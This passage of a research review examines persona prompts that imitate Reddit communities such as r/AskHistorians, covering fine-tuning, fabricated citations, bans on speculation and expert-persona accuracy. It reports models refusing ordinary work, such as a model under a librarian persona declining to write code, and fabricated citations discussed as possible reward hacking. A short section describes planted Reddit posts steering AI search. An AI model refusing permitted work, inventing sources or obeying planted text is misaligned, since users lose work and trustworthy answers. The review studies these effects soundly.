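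*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that models match a demographic group less well when given an explicit style guide than when given only the group's name and left to infer the style. If the same holds for online communities, adding detailed style instructions to a subreddit's name could make the imitation worse.

Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, studied imitation of gender rather than of communities. They asked Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, to paraphrase short passages in a male and a female style. One prompt gave only the labels. The other added lists of traits, which described men as "direct, forceful, assertive" and women as tentative and prone to hedging and apologising. A tool that predicts a writer's gender from word choice then scored each pair.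 The female version scored as more female than the male one in 72% of pairs with the labels alone, and in 64% with the trait lists.

That is weak evidence for a general rule. The researchers used a tenth of the 1,954 passages, so the difference amounts to about 16 pairs. The style guide was a list of stereotypes, and a more accurate one might have worked better. The scoring tool also gives higher scores to typical vocabulary, which a model may reproduce more readily from a label than from an abstract description such as "task-oriented".

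Park and colleagues found the reverse. Including a subreddit's goal and rules nearly doubled the rate at which judges mistook the imitation for the real thing. The results probably differ because of what was in each model's training data. Llama 2 was trained on an enormous amount of text by and about men and women, so a crude list could only distort how it represented them. GPT-3's training data contained nothing from subreddits that did not yet exist, so the description was its only source of information about them.

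If that explanation is right, pasting in the rules should improve the imitation more for a new or obscure subreddit than for a famous one such as r/AskHistorians. The losses in *Handle with CARE* when the prompt added a self-description are consistent with this, because most of those subreddits were well established. No study has tested this prediction directly with subreddit rules.

### Training on the community's own text

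Fine-tuning is the main alternative to prompting. In *Community-Cross-Instruct*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o batches of comments on one topic from several subreddits and had it write a question and the answer each community would give. They then fine-tuned two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5, on one community's answers at a time rather than on the raw comments, which are noisy. The communities were five political subreddits and three about diet.

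The test used multiple-choice questions about each community's views. The table gives average accuracy on topics the fine-tuning had not covered.

| Model and subject | Subreddit name only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, politics | 54.9% | 55.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, diet | 58.9% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5, politics | 64.2% | 62.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-3.5, diet | 61.1% | 63.7% | 62.6% |

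Fine-tuning had no clear advantage over naming the subreddit in the prompt. Combining the two worked best for politics and fine-tuning alone worked best for diet, but most of the differences were small. GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the answer key, which probably favours the fine-tuned models, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Naming the subreddit might have compared even better without that advantage.

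They also tried putting 300 relevant comments in the prompt with no subreddit name. On the same new topics, Llama scored only 20% on politics, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-3.5 scored 50%. Llama did about as badly in the paper's main test, where many of its replies to these long prompts were irrelevant text. This seems to conflict with Lin and Wei's finding that raw conversations help most, probably because some older models handled long prompts badly.

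Fine-tuning can bring the sentiment of a model's text closer to that of a community's comments. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small IBM model, Granite 4.1 3B, on comments from subreddits about urban life and well-being. They measured how far the mix of positive and negative sentiment in the model's text differed from that in real comments, with zero meaning no difference. The unmodified model scored 0.30, and the fine-tuned versions scored between 0.07 and 0.11.

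In the same study, Ghaffari and colleagues trained five versions, each with a different way of dividing users into communities. The version that divided them by subreddit produced the most recognisable text, which a simple classifier could assign to the right one of ten communities about 2.6 times as well as chance. But its output as a whole was the least similar to real comments of the five. This may be because it overused whatever set each subreddit apart, whereas most real comments could have appeared in almost any subreddit. An imitation that readers easily recognise as r/AskHistorians may likewise exaggerate the forum's distinctive features.

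### Copying a community's mistakes

Fidelity scores compare a model's output with what a community says or likes, whether or not that is true. He and colleagues' survey includes a question on the key concern about marijuana use among young people, and the answer key has mental health for r/Liberal, a gateway to harder drugs for r/Conservative, and addiction for r/AskThe_Donald. Different answers are reasonable for a question about priorities, but the same scoring would give a model full marks for repeating a diet forum's false belief about nutrition and penalise it for correcting the belief. He and colleagues also warn that models adapted to communities may hallucinate, so a false statement in the output might not be one the community believes.

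Park and colleagues give an example of a convincing but ill-informed reply. Their version of GPT-3 had learned nothing about the pandemic, and when they asked it what COVID-19 was, it described an amendment to the constitution of the "Federated States of Brazil". Yet in a simulated subreddit about COVID vaccines, it wrote a reply that recommended avoiding vaccines altogether, on the grounds that each year's flu vaccine does not exactly match the circulating viruses. The reply helps a designer predict what might go wrong on a new forum, because real members might well post it, but it is bad advice for someone deciding whether to get vaccinated.

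A model that imitated a forum's members perfectly would be as accurate as they are, so the imitation would improve accuracy only if their answers were more reliable than the model's usual answers. This may be true of r/AskHistorians, at least if the model imitates the answers that moderators leave up.

No prompt makes a model imitate a community that closely, however, and models copy the manner of its answers much more easily than the reading and checking behind them. In *VASTU*, GPT-4o sometimes wrongly predicted that a community would value a comment because it sounded authoritative, when the comment was factually wrong or missed the nuance that expert forums such as r/AskHistorians require.

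## Citing sources and avoiding speculation

The rules that most directly affect whether an answer is true are those that ask for sources and those that forbid guessing. Sourcing rules are meant to let readers check claims, and they show up in answers as references. Bans on speculation are meant to keep people from answering when they don't know, and they show up as a firm tone with no "probably" or "I think".

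Someone in an online community who cites a passage has generally read it, and other members can ask what it says. But a language model without web access predicts a reference the same way it predicts the rest of its answer, so it can write a plausible but false reference as easily as a true one.

The question about Roman soldiers and salt shows how an answer can meet both rules in form only. This answer is again constructed:

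> Early legionaries received part of their pay in salt (Pliny the Elder, *Natural History* 31.89). The word *salarium* originally meant a soldier's allowance for buying salt.

The reference is real, but Pliny doesn't support the claim, and the second sentence states the dictionary compilers' conjecture as fact. A better answer would call the salt allowance a guess, though a reader scanning for hedges would think that answer more speculative.

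### References that don't exist

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models without web search give a real reference when asked for one. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it, with title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. In 55.4% of about 24,500 responses, the title matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half of the requests, to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

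Models that found a real paper often got its details wrong:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Every detail correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 48.1% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 14.9% |

The journal and year were nearly always right in these references, but the author list was right only about half the time. When it was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the others. This is a fairly minor fault, because a reader can still find the paper by its title. Other responses were more misleading, such as one that gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

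Invented references may be harder to detect in history than in medicine, because many primary sources are in archives that no general index covers. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other models invent archival references. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15% of its emailed reference questions, and some of these cite documents that don't exist. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's services for researchers, says it is much harder for staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. Good r/AskHistorians answers draw on primary sources, so a model that imitates them will tend to produce the kind of reference that is hardest to disprove.

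### What happens when a prompt asks for citations

Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference every time, so their study can't show the effect of asking. Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) varied the request and kept the models the same. Twelve open models, some only pre-trained and some also post-trained, answered 900 questions about US case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions were about works that don't exist, so any citation for them was wrong.

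Each model answered every question under several prompts. With a plain prompt, an estimated 34% of the post-trained models' answers contained at least one fabricated citation. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, 74% did. When it asked for a long, thorough answer without mentioning sources, about 45% did, so length explains only part of the rise. Naboulsi's preregistered checking procedure missed some fabrications and showed a smaller but still large rise, from 32% to 57%.

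Part of the effect came from models citing more works per answer, which gave them more chances to invent one. Naboulsi also built an automatic judge that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, such as number and format, and not on whether the works existed. It rated the post-trained models' answers above those of models without post-training 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. If developers' own evaluations work at all like this, training could reward fabrication. Naboulsi considers this possible but unproven, since the results could also be explained by models following instructions, as a model told to supply two citations may do so even if it has to invent them.

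The obedience explanation matters most for a subreddit's rules, because the model receives them as instructions. Adding a sourcing rule to the prompt would probably make models like these give more references, both real and invented. These models were fairly small (8 to 72 billion parameters), and the strongest current models may respond differently. Nobody appears to have compared one model's references with and without a community's sourcing rule.

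### References from models with web search

A model that can search the web can cite pages it has found, but it can still make up addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers from ten systems. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. The archive misses some real pages, so the counts are approximate.

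| System | Dead links | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

None of the dead links from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had any record in the archive, which suggests that these models sometimes wrote addresses without retrieving anything. Longer reference lists were no more reliable. Gemini's deep research mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, gave about 113 links per question and had the highest rate of invented links.

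A second test used three somewhat newer models and questions from 32 fields. Of the links they gave, 4.2% were dead for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Theology had the highest overall rate of dead links and classical studies had one of the highest, so answers about Rome may be especially prone to them.

These rates are much lower than those Topaz and colleagues reported, but comparing the two studies can't show how much web search helps, because one counted links and the other whole responses, and they used different questions and models. *GhostCite* (2026) made a more direct comparison and found that online search had no consistent effect across 13 models, whose rates of invalid citations ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan. Naboulsi also cites an earlier finding of fabrication rates between 17% and 33% in commercial legal research tools, which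 search a database of cases before they answer.

Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

### Whether the source supports the claim

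The misleading Pliny reference would pass all of these tests, because the work exists and the passage number is right. Topaz and colleagues tested only whether a source exists and whether its details are correct, as did Rao and colleagues. Naboulsi planned a separate count of real works cited for claims they don't support, but recorded none. This is probably because the judge mostly examined citations that a database search had failed to confirm, which would rarely have included a real work.

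Readers can't be relied on to catch such errors either. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers to assess a model's answers to questions about papers that these experts had written. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, answered using passages that a search system had retrieved from the papers.

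Before they were given a checklist, all ten experts noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed fabricated citation details, and that was by chance, because the mistake was in the expert's own name. After the researchers gave them a checklist that mentioned citations, between five and eight experts reported such errors (the paper's text and table disagree). The study didn't measure how many experts looked up a reference or how many errors there were to find. Still, these readers knew the cited papers better than almost anyone, and a casual reader who sees a passage number from Pliny is even less likely to check it.

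Good sources can greatly improve the answers of people who know how to use them. Gao and colleagues put questions from their test on the Chinese imperial examinations to about 20 history professors and doctoral students. Those who answered from memory scored 29.3 out of 100, and those who could consult references scored 60.7. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 34.2. References helped the historians most with defining historical terms, raising their score from 35 to 74.

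When Gao and colleagues gave the seven closed-source models passages retrieved from Chinese Wikipedia, the models averaged 20.2, compared with 23.1 under the historian prompt. Adding more passages could lower scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 27.4 to 25.5 as the number rose from 10 to 100. The historians presumably had better material than Wikipedia, so this isn't a fair test of what models could do with good sources.

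Prompting a model to answer as a good r/AskHistorians contributor doesn't give it the books that such a contributor can consult, so its references may suggest research it never did.

### Imitating a forum or retrieving its posts

When a user asks for an answer in the manner of r/AskHistorians, a model with web search might retrieve the forum's threads on the subject instead of imitating them. A retrieved answer was written by a real person, passed moderation, and can be read on the forum, while an imitation is new text that no historian has seen. The two can look the same unless the model links to the thread.

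Models differ greatly in how often they cite Reddit. In the second test by Rao and colleagues, Reddit accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations and less than 1% of those from the other two models.

Retrieval also lets outsiders influence the answer. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which 13 words of planted text on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia were often enough to make AI agents produce spam. Moderators of a biohacking subreddit say in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments have been covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick up their claims. r/AskHistorians removes so many comments that planted ones probably don't last long, but most forums are less strict.

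When a model imitates a community member without retrieving any text, it isn't exposed to newly planted posts, but it also has no post to show the user as a source.

### What a ban on speculation can do

A ban on speculation can affect a model's answers in at least three ways. The model might withhold claims it has little basis for, make the same claims without hedging, or refuse many more questions, including ones it would have answered correctly. The table illustrates each effect with invented numbers for 100 questions.

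| Effect of the ban | Right | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, unhedged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Fewer guesses | 68 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Hedges removed | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Wide refusal | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

If a ban on speculation only makes the model remove its hedges, readers get the worst result, because the answers contain as many mistakes as before but no warnings. A count of hedged guesses would make this look like the best result, since none are left. The only way to tell whether the model is guessing less or only hedging less is to mark the answers and count the refusals.

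### Why models guess

Naboulsi summarises an explanation by Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that the usual ways of training and testing models reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with any chance at all of being right then does best to guess. If a wrong answer instead costs *c* points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing pays on average only when

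*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With a penalty of three points, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Even careful tests can reward guessing. Gao and colleagues deduct five points for an invented reference and one for chatty language, but they raise any negative total to zero, which is what a model would get for declining to answer. A model with no relevant knowledge therefore scores no lower by making up an answer and references than by declining.

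Models may contain some of the information they would need to avoid fabricating citations. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of one small model, Tülu 3 8B, to separate its real citations from its fabricated ones. Given a pair with one of each, the classifier would pick out the real one about 89% of the time. It worked on questions it had not seen in training, and the difficulty of the questions did not explain the result. Naboulsi concludes only that the model's activity differs when it writes fabricated citations, not that the model knows they are fake.

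### Permission to say "I don't know"

An instruction can make models more cautious about citing sources. One of Naboulsi's prompts told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation and that they should admit it instead of guessing. Across all twelve models, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% under the plain prompt to 32%. The figure doesn't show whether the other answers admitted uncertainty or made the same claims without a source.

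Naboulsi also describes a 2026 study in which Ren and colleagues tested leading models on difficult science problems. Their prompts were meant to stop the models from reaching answers by illegitimate shortcuts, and every prompt allowed a model to say that it couldn't solve the problem. The rate at which models said this rose from 0% to 27%. The prompts were elaborate, so permission to give up may not account for the whole increase.

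In both studies, the prompt included an instruction for what the model should do instead of guessing. A forum's ban on speculation usually doesn't include one, since human members can stay silent. A model has to reply, so it might treat the ban as an instruction about tone. Adding "say so if you don't know" to the forum's rules would give the model an alternative to guessing, although the studies tested neither personas nor subreddit rules.

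Some models decline without any such instruction. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 15%, on the grounds that they couldn't supply reliable details. Every other model declined fewer than 3%. When Opus 4.8 answered, it invented 21% of its references, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly every request and invented 13%. Declining so often therefore did not make Opus 4.8's remaining answers unusually reliable.

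Opus 4.8 may still have had good reason to decline. The prompt demanded a complete reference, so a model that could recall only the title and first author had to invent the rest or refuse. Sonnet 4.5 usually answered anyway, and only a fifth of its responses were correct in every detail. The better behaviour depends on whether the user wants a lead to follow up or a reference to copy into a bibliography. A model given a persona may also refuse because the question falls outside the role's supposed expertise.

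Invented sources and refusals can both occur on the same set of problems. For *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected about 14,000 research-level mathematics problems, most of them unsolved at the time, and had two open models produce 220,000 attempts at them. Before using the attempts as training data, they removed those with fabricated citations and those in which the model had not really tried.

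No one has tested whether a community's ban on speculation leads a model to guess less, hedge less or refuse more. Questions with no known answer, such as the origin of the word *salarium*, would test this well because a model can't get them right by remembering more. A model that follows the purpose of the ban will say that nobody knows, instead of choosing an explanation and stating it firmly just to avoid sounding speculative.

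## Whether the answers are more often right

People who name a careful community in order to get more correct answers rely on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Careful communities write more accurate text than most people do.
2. Naming such a community moves a model's output towards that text.
3. So the model's answers become more accurate.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if naming the community leads the model to reproduce the community's facts as well as its manner, and if the community is more accurate than the model is without the name. The second condition is hard to meet when an assistant already writes carefully. In the toy mixture above, the assistant could gain one point at most.

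No study has tested whether putting a subreddit's name and rules in the prompt makes a model's answers more often right. The closest evidence comes from the many studies that test whether a model gets more questions right when the prompt calls it an expert. They are relevant because "a good r/AskHistorians contributor" also implies competence, but applying their results to subreddit members is an inference.

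### How accurate careful communities are

r/AskHistorians moderators delete answers they think are wrong, which should make the remaining ones more reliable than average, though nobody seems to know by how much. Researchers have looked harder at health forums. *Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones* found no obvious misinformation in the Reddit threads it covered, and commenters generally knew the limits of their knowledge. *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a 2016 analysis of 25 threads from Reddit and two other sites, which found most of the information to be of reasonable quality whether or not the writer was a doctor.

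*Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums* is less favourable. It says much of the advice from non-physicians on r/Dermatology promotes homeopathic treatments that lack evidence, and warns that commenters may falsely reassure someone with a suspicious mole. These are background claims in a paper about bots that respond to misinformation, not measured rates. A rate would be hard to measure, since the dermatologists who graded 300 Reddit posts for the pandemic study agreed on the diagnosis only 52.3% of the time, perhaps because the photographs were poor.

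Votes are a worse guide to accuracy than moderation. *She's Reddit* (2018) cites evidence that users upvote contributions without reading them. *ComPO* (2024), a project on tailoring language models to particular communities' preferences, had annotators predict which of two replies a subreddit would upvote. They were instructed to treat factual errors as minor and self-contradiction as a significant flaw. That was the researchers' assumption about Reddit voters, though it seems realistic.

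The first premise is therefore plausible for a strictly moderated forum and doubtful for one that relies on votes.

### Whether the name moves the model towards accurate text

The evidence on imitation partly supports the second premise. Naming a community shifts a model's tone and typical attitudes, but barely helps it match what members say about a particular post. Joshi and colleagues also found some support for the idea that models sort writers by truthfulness. They could predict from a model's internal activity, before it answered, whether the answer would be truthful. But they used ordinary questions and didn't name a community.

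Models also have trouble recognising what the strictest forums accept. *Watch Your Language* (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to reproduce moderators' decisions in many subreddits. The model agreed with them 81.5% of the time on r/movies, but its worst results, 41.7% on r/AskHistorians and 38.5% on r/askscience, were below the 50% expected from a coin toss. These two are the sort of forums that people name when they want accuracy. The paper suggests that decisions on expert forums need a lot of outside knowledge, which its set-up didn't supply. GPT-3.5 is also old, and judging comments is a different task from writing them.

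### Expert personas on exam questions

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, is the broadest test of expert personas on commercial models. It tested four OpenAI models and two Google models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first set was GPQA Diamond, 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score 65%. The second was 300 ten-option questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, because a model's answer to a hard question often changes between attempts.

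Some prompts described the model as a "world-class expert" in a named field. Others described it as a layperson with no special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA, no expert persona reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question (a physicist for physics). The only significant gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 9.8 percentage points higher when told to answer as a young child. On MMLU-Pro, no expert persona significantly improved five of the six models, and accuracy fell significantly in nine cases.

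Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, as all five expert personas in the MMLU-Pro test raised its score, the engineering expert by 8.9 points. Basil and colleagues suspect a quirk of that model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. With this many comparisons, a few will look significant by luck, which is probably the best explanation of the young child persona's success. Five gains in one model are harder to dismiss as luck, although the five prompts differed only in the name of the field, so their scores would tend to rise or fall together.

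The low-knowledge personas reduced accuracy more. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA, and the toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine. This makes sense because a prompt can lead a model to answer less accurately than it is able to, but calling it a physicist doesn't add to its knowledge of physics.

A mismatched expert persona could also stop the model from answering. When the prompt gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an unrelated expertise, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge. A model prompted to answer as a member of a history forum might likewise decline a chemistry question that it could otherwise answer.

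The baseline in this study already had some persona, because its system prompt called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The results therefore show what a more specific title adds to that description. Someone who adds a role to a commercial chatbot with its own hidden instructions is in roughly the same position.

### Longer personas and small models

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* found a more consistent loss of accuracy. It tested factual knowledge with MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal one of about five tokens ("You are a STEM expert") and 66.3% with one of about 150 tokens. The long personas list degrees, decades of experience and good habits such as checking every calculation.

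Personas improved some written answers. A second model scored replies to 80 open-ended tasks from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the average score by 0.65 for extracting information from text and by 0.60 for science and engineering, with smaller gains in writing. In one example, the persona led the model to add a subject line and a list of specific questions to a request for feedback on a financial report, and the score rose from 7 to 9. The average score for coding fell by 0.65. Each category had only ten tasks, so these figures are rough.

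One of the losses was on a simple probability question. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly calculated that two dice total at least 3 with probability 35/36. When prompted to answer as a mathematician, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, but there is only one.

The researchers' explanation is that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. They call this a possible explanation, and they didn't test it directly. It fits their observations that longer personas did more harm and that models with more training on system prompts lost more. The losses varied enormously, however:

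| Model | No persona | Matched expert | Average of 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The 22-point drop in Llama-3.1-8B's score probably doesn't reflect lost knowledge. Its score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, though the "expert" persona for those questions was just a helpful assistant. With the same persona, its score on miscellaneous subjects fell only about six points. The test compared the probabilities the models gave to the letters A, B, C and D instead of having them write answers, so a prompt that made a model favour one letter could ruin its score. Removing Llama's default system prompt without adding a persona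 also lowered its score by 4.4 points, so part of the drop may come from replacing that prompt.

### Relevant expertise and irrelevant details

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reached a milder conclusion about experts. They tested nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each persona *p* and task *T*, they calculated

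advantage(*p*, *T*) = accuracy(*p*, *T*) − accuracy(no persona, *T*).

Some expert personas were fixed for the whole task, and another model wrote others for each question. For "What do elephants think of humans?", the tailored experts were in biology, zoology and elephants. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best with moderately specialised experts, which significantly improved 37% of tasks and harmed none. Gemma-2-27B did badly with the most specialised experts, which harmed 22% of tasks and helped in 11%.

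"Positive or not significant" is a generous standard, because a persona that has no effect always meets it. Averaged over models and tasks, the tailored experts did raise scores, but each step up in specialisation added only 0.8 points. History is the most encouraging subject for r/AskHistorians, because expertise either improved the history scores or did not harm them in all nine models. In physics and engineering, expertise either lowered scores or made no difference.

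The same models were surprisingly sensitive to details that should not matter. Some personas had only a name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, and others only a favourite colour. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, since for each task it takes the lowest advantage among twelve names or six colours:

robustness(*T*) = min over irrelevant *p* of advantage(*p*, *T*).

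The worst of twelve results will usually be negative even if names have no effect. But a separate analysis of the averages also found significant drops, so chance alone doesn't explain the negative results. A community persona contains many such details, including a username, a posting history and a mention of Reddit itself.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes, and having them answer without a persona and then revise the answer in role. Both methods reduced the harm from names and colours in models of 70 billion parameters or more, but generally made things worse in smaller ones.

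### Why the studies disagree

Basil and colleagues found that expert personas mostly had no effect on accuracy, *Principled Personas* found no effect or a small gain, and the MMLU study found a loss.

| Study | Persona | How the model answers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil and colleagues | A sentence or so | Writes an answer, 25 times | Commercial, 2024–2025 |
| *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* | 5 to 150 tokens | Ranks four letters by probability | Open, mostly 7–8 billion parameters |
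| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | One sentence, sometimes tailored to the question | Writes an answer, once | Open, 2–72 billion parameters |

Prompt length explains part of the disagreement at most. In the MMLU study, a five-token persona, about as short as those in *Principled Personas*, lowered scores by 3.6 points. The choice of models can't explain everything either, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining differences are the tasks and the scoring. A model can recover from an odd opening if it writes out its answer, but not if it must choose a letter immediately. This seems the most likely explanation for the larger losses on MMLU, though nobody has tested the same questions in both formats. If this is right, the MMLU figures overstate the loss of accuracy in forum-style answers, which models always write out.

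In *Principled Personas*, larger models gained more from tailored expert personas, and they also had more knowledge for a prompt to bring out.

Earlier results were more favourable, with several papers from 2023 and 2024 reporting that roles improved reasoning or factual answers. A prompt guide on Reddit already included "Act as a {role}" in June 2023. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI models, and some had not tested prompts without a persona for comparison. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected personas to help a great deal when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

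### Tests published in 2026

Newer studies have moved from exam questions towards the kind of writing people request. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,140 open-ended questions, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs or how higher interest rates bring down inflation. These resemble forum posts more than exam questions do, though the model tested, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

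| Prompt | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Role chosen to fit the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

The roles made answers deeper and harder to follow but barely changed their judged accuracy. They slightly raised the overall score on requests for advice and lowered it on requests for explanation. Most questions on r/AskHistorians are requests for explanation, so this evidence suggests that a role is more likely to make answers there less clear than to improve them overall.

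*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on requests from real chat logs in which a user had assigned a role. Each request was also tested with the role removed. In one pair, the task was to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, and the prompts differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". The response was a generic pipeline without the phrase, but with it the response included the point that the usual large doses of fluid can be dangerous after a brain injury.

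Most models' answers became more expert in this way, but all eight became worse at following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. A program checked those instructions, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Instructions followed | Judged correctness | Expert depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +4.5 | +7.7 |
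| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −4.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +1.6 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +9.1 | +19.3 |

The mildly encouraging correctness scores aren't reliable. Qwen3.5-397B judged the answers, and the four Qwen models showed the largest gains. When Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models rescore 200 pairs, the effect on correctness was positive with some judges and negative with others.

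Most models also gave slightly more unsupported details when they had a persona. In the largest Qwen model's answers, the most common kinds were statistics (about a third) and named people or institutions (a quarter). The increase disappeared after adjusting for length, so personas seem to add unsupported details mainly by making answers longer. The judge didn't look anything up, so some of these details may be true.

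In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on coding, using short biographies of two software engineers and a research librarian as personas. Neither engineer persona raised the share of tests that the code passed, but the models' code already passed 92% and 97% without a persona, so there was little room for a gain.

Under the librarian persona, which was meant as a neutral comparison, Opus passed only 67%. In 55 of 60 replies it added a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and in 12 it wrote no code. If those 12 tasks were typical, the refusals alone account for nearly three-quarters of the drop. GPT-5.5 wrote the code with no disclaimers and fell only from 97% to 95%. The biography contained no instruction to avoid programming, so Opus must have inferred what a librarian would decline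 to do. A community persona can lead a model to make the same kind of inference, and a user can't tell in advance which models will.

Other recent results vary just as much by model. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared accuracy with and without ten demographic personas. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points on average, though it had lost 22 in the MMLU test. GPT-OSS 20B lost 8.5 points, partly because it returned many empty answers. The accuracy of frontier models changed by at most 0.8 points.

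Individual personas can still make a large difference, which may be why some users trust them. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), one frontier model's score on a subjective checking task ranged from 0.416 to 0.792 across 1,500 personas, where 1 would be perfect. But the researchers found the best persona by comparing the results for all 1,500 with human answers. A user who picks one subreddit has no such answers to check against, and may credit the persona for a single good reply that was due to luck.

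### Personas for the person asking

A prompt can describe who is answering ("Answer as a member of r/AskHistorians") or who is asking ("I'm a member of r/AskHistorians"). The two are easy to confuse but have different effects. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied descriptions of the asker, using six models and five sets of factual questions whose right answers don't depend on who is asking.

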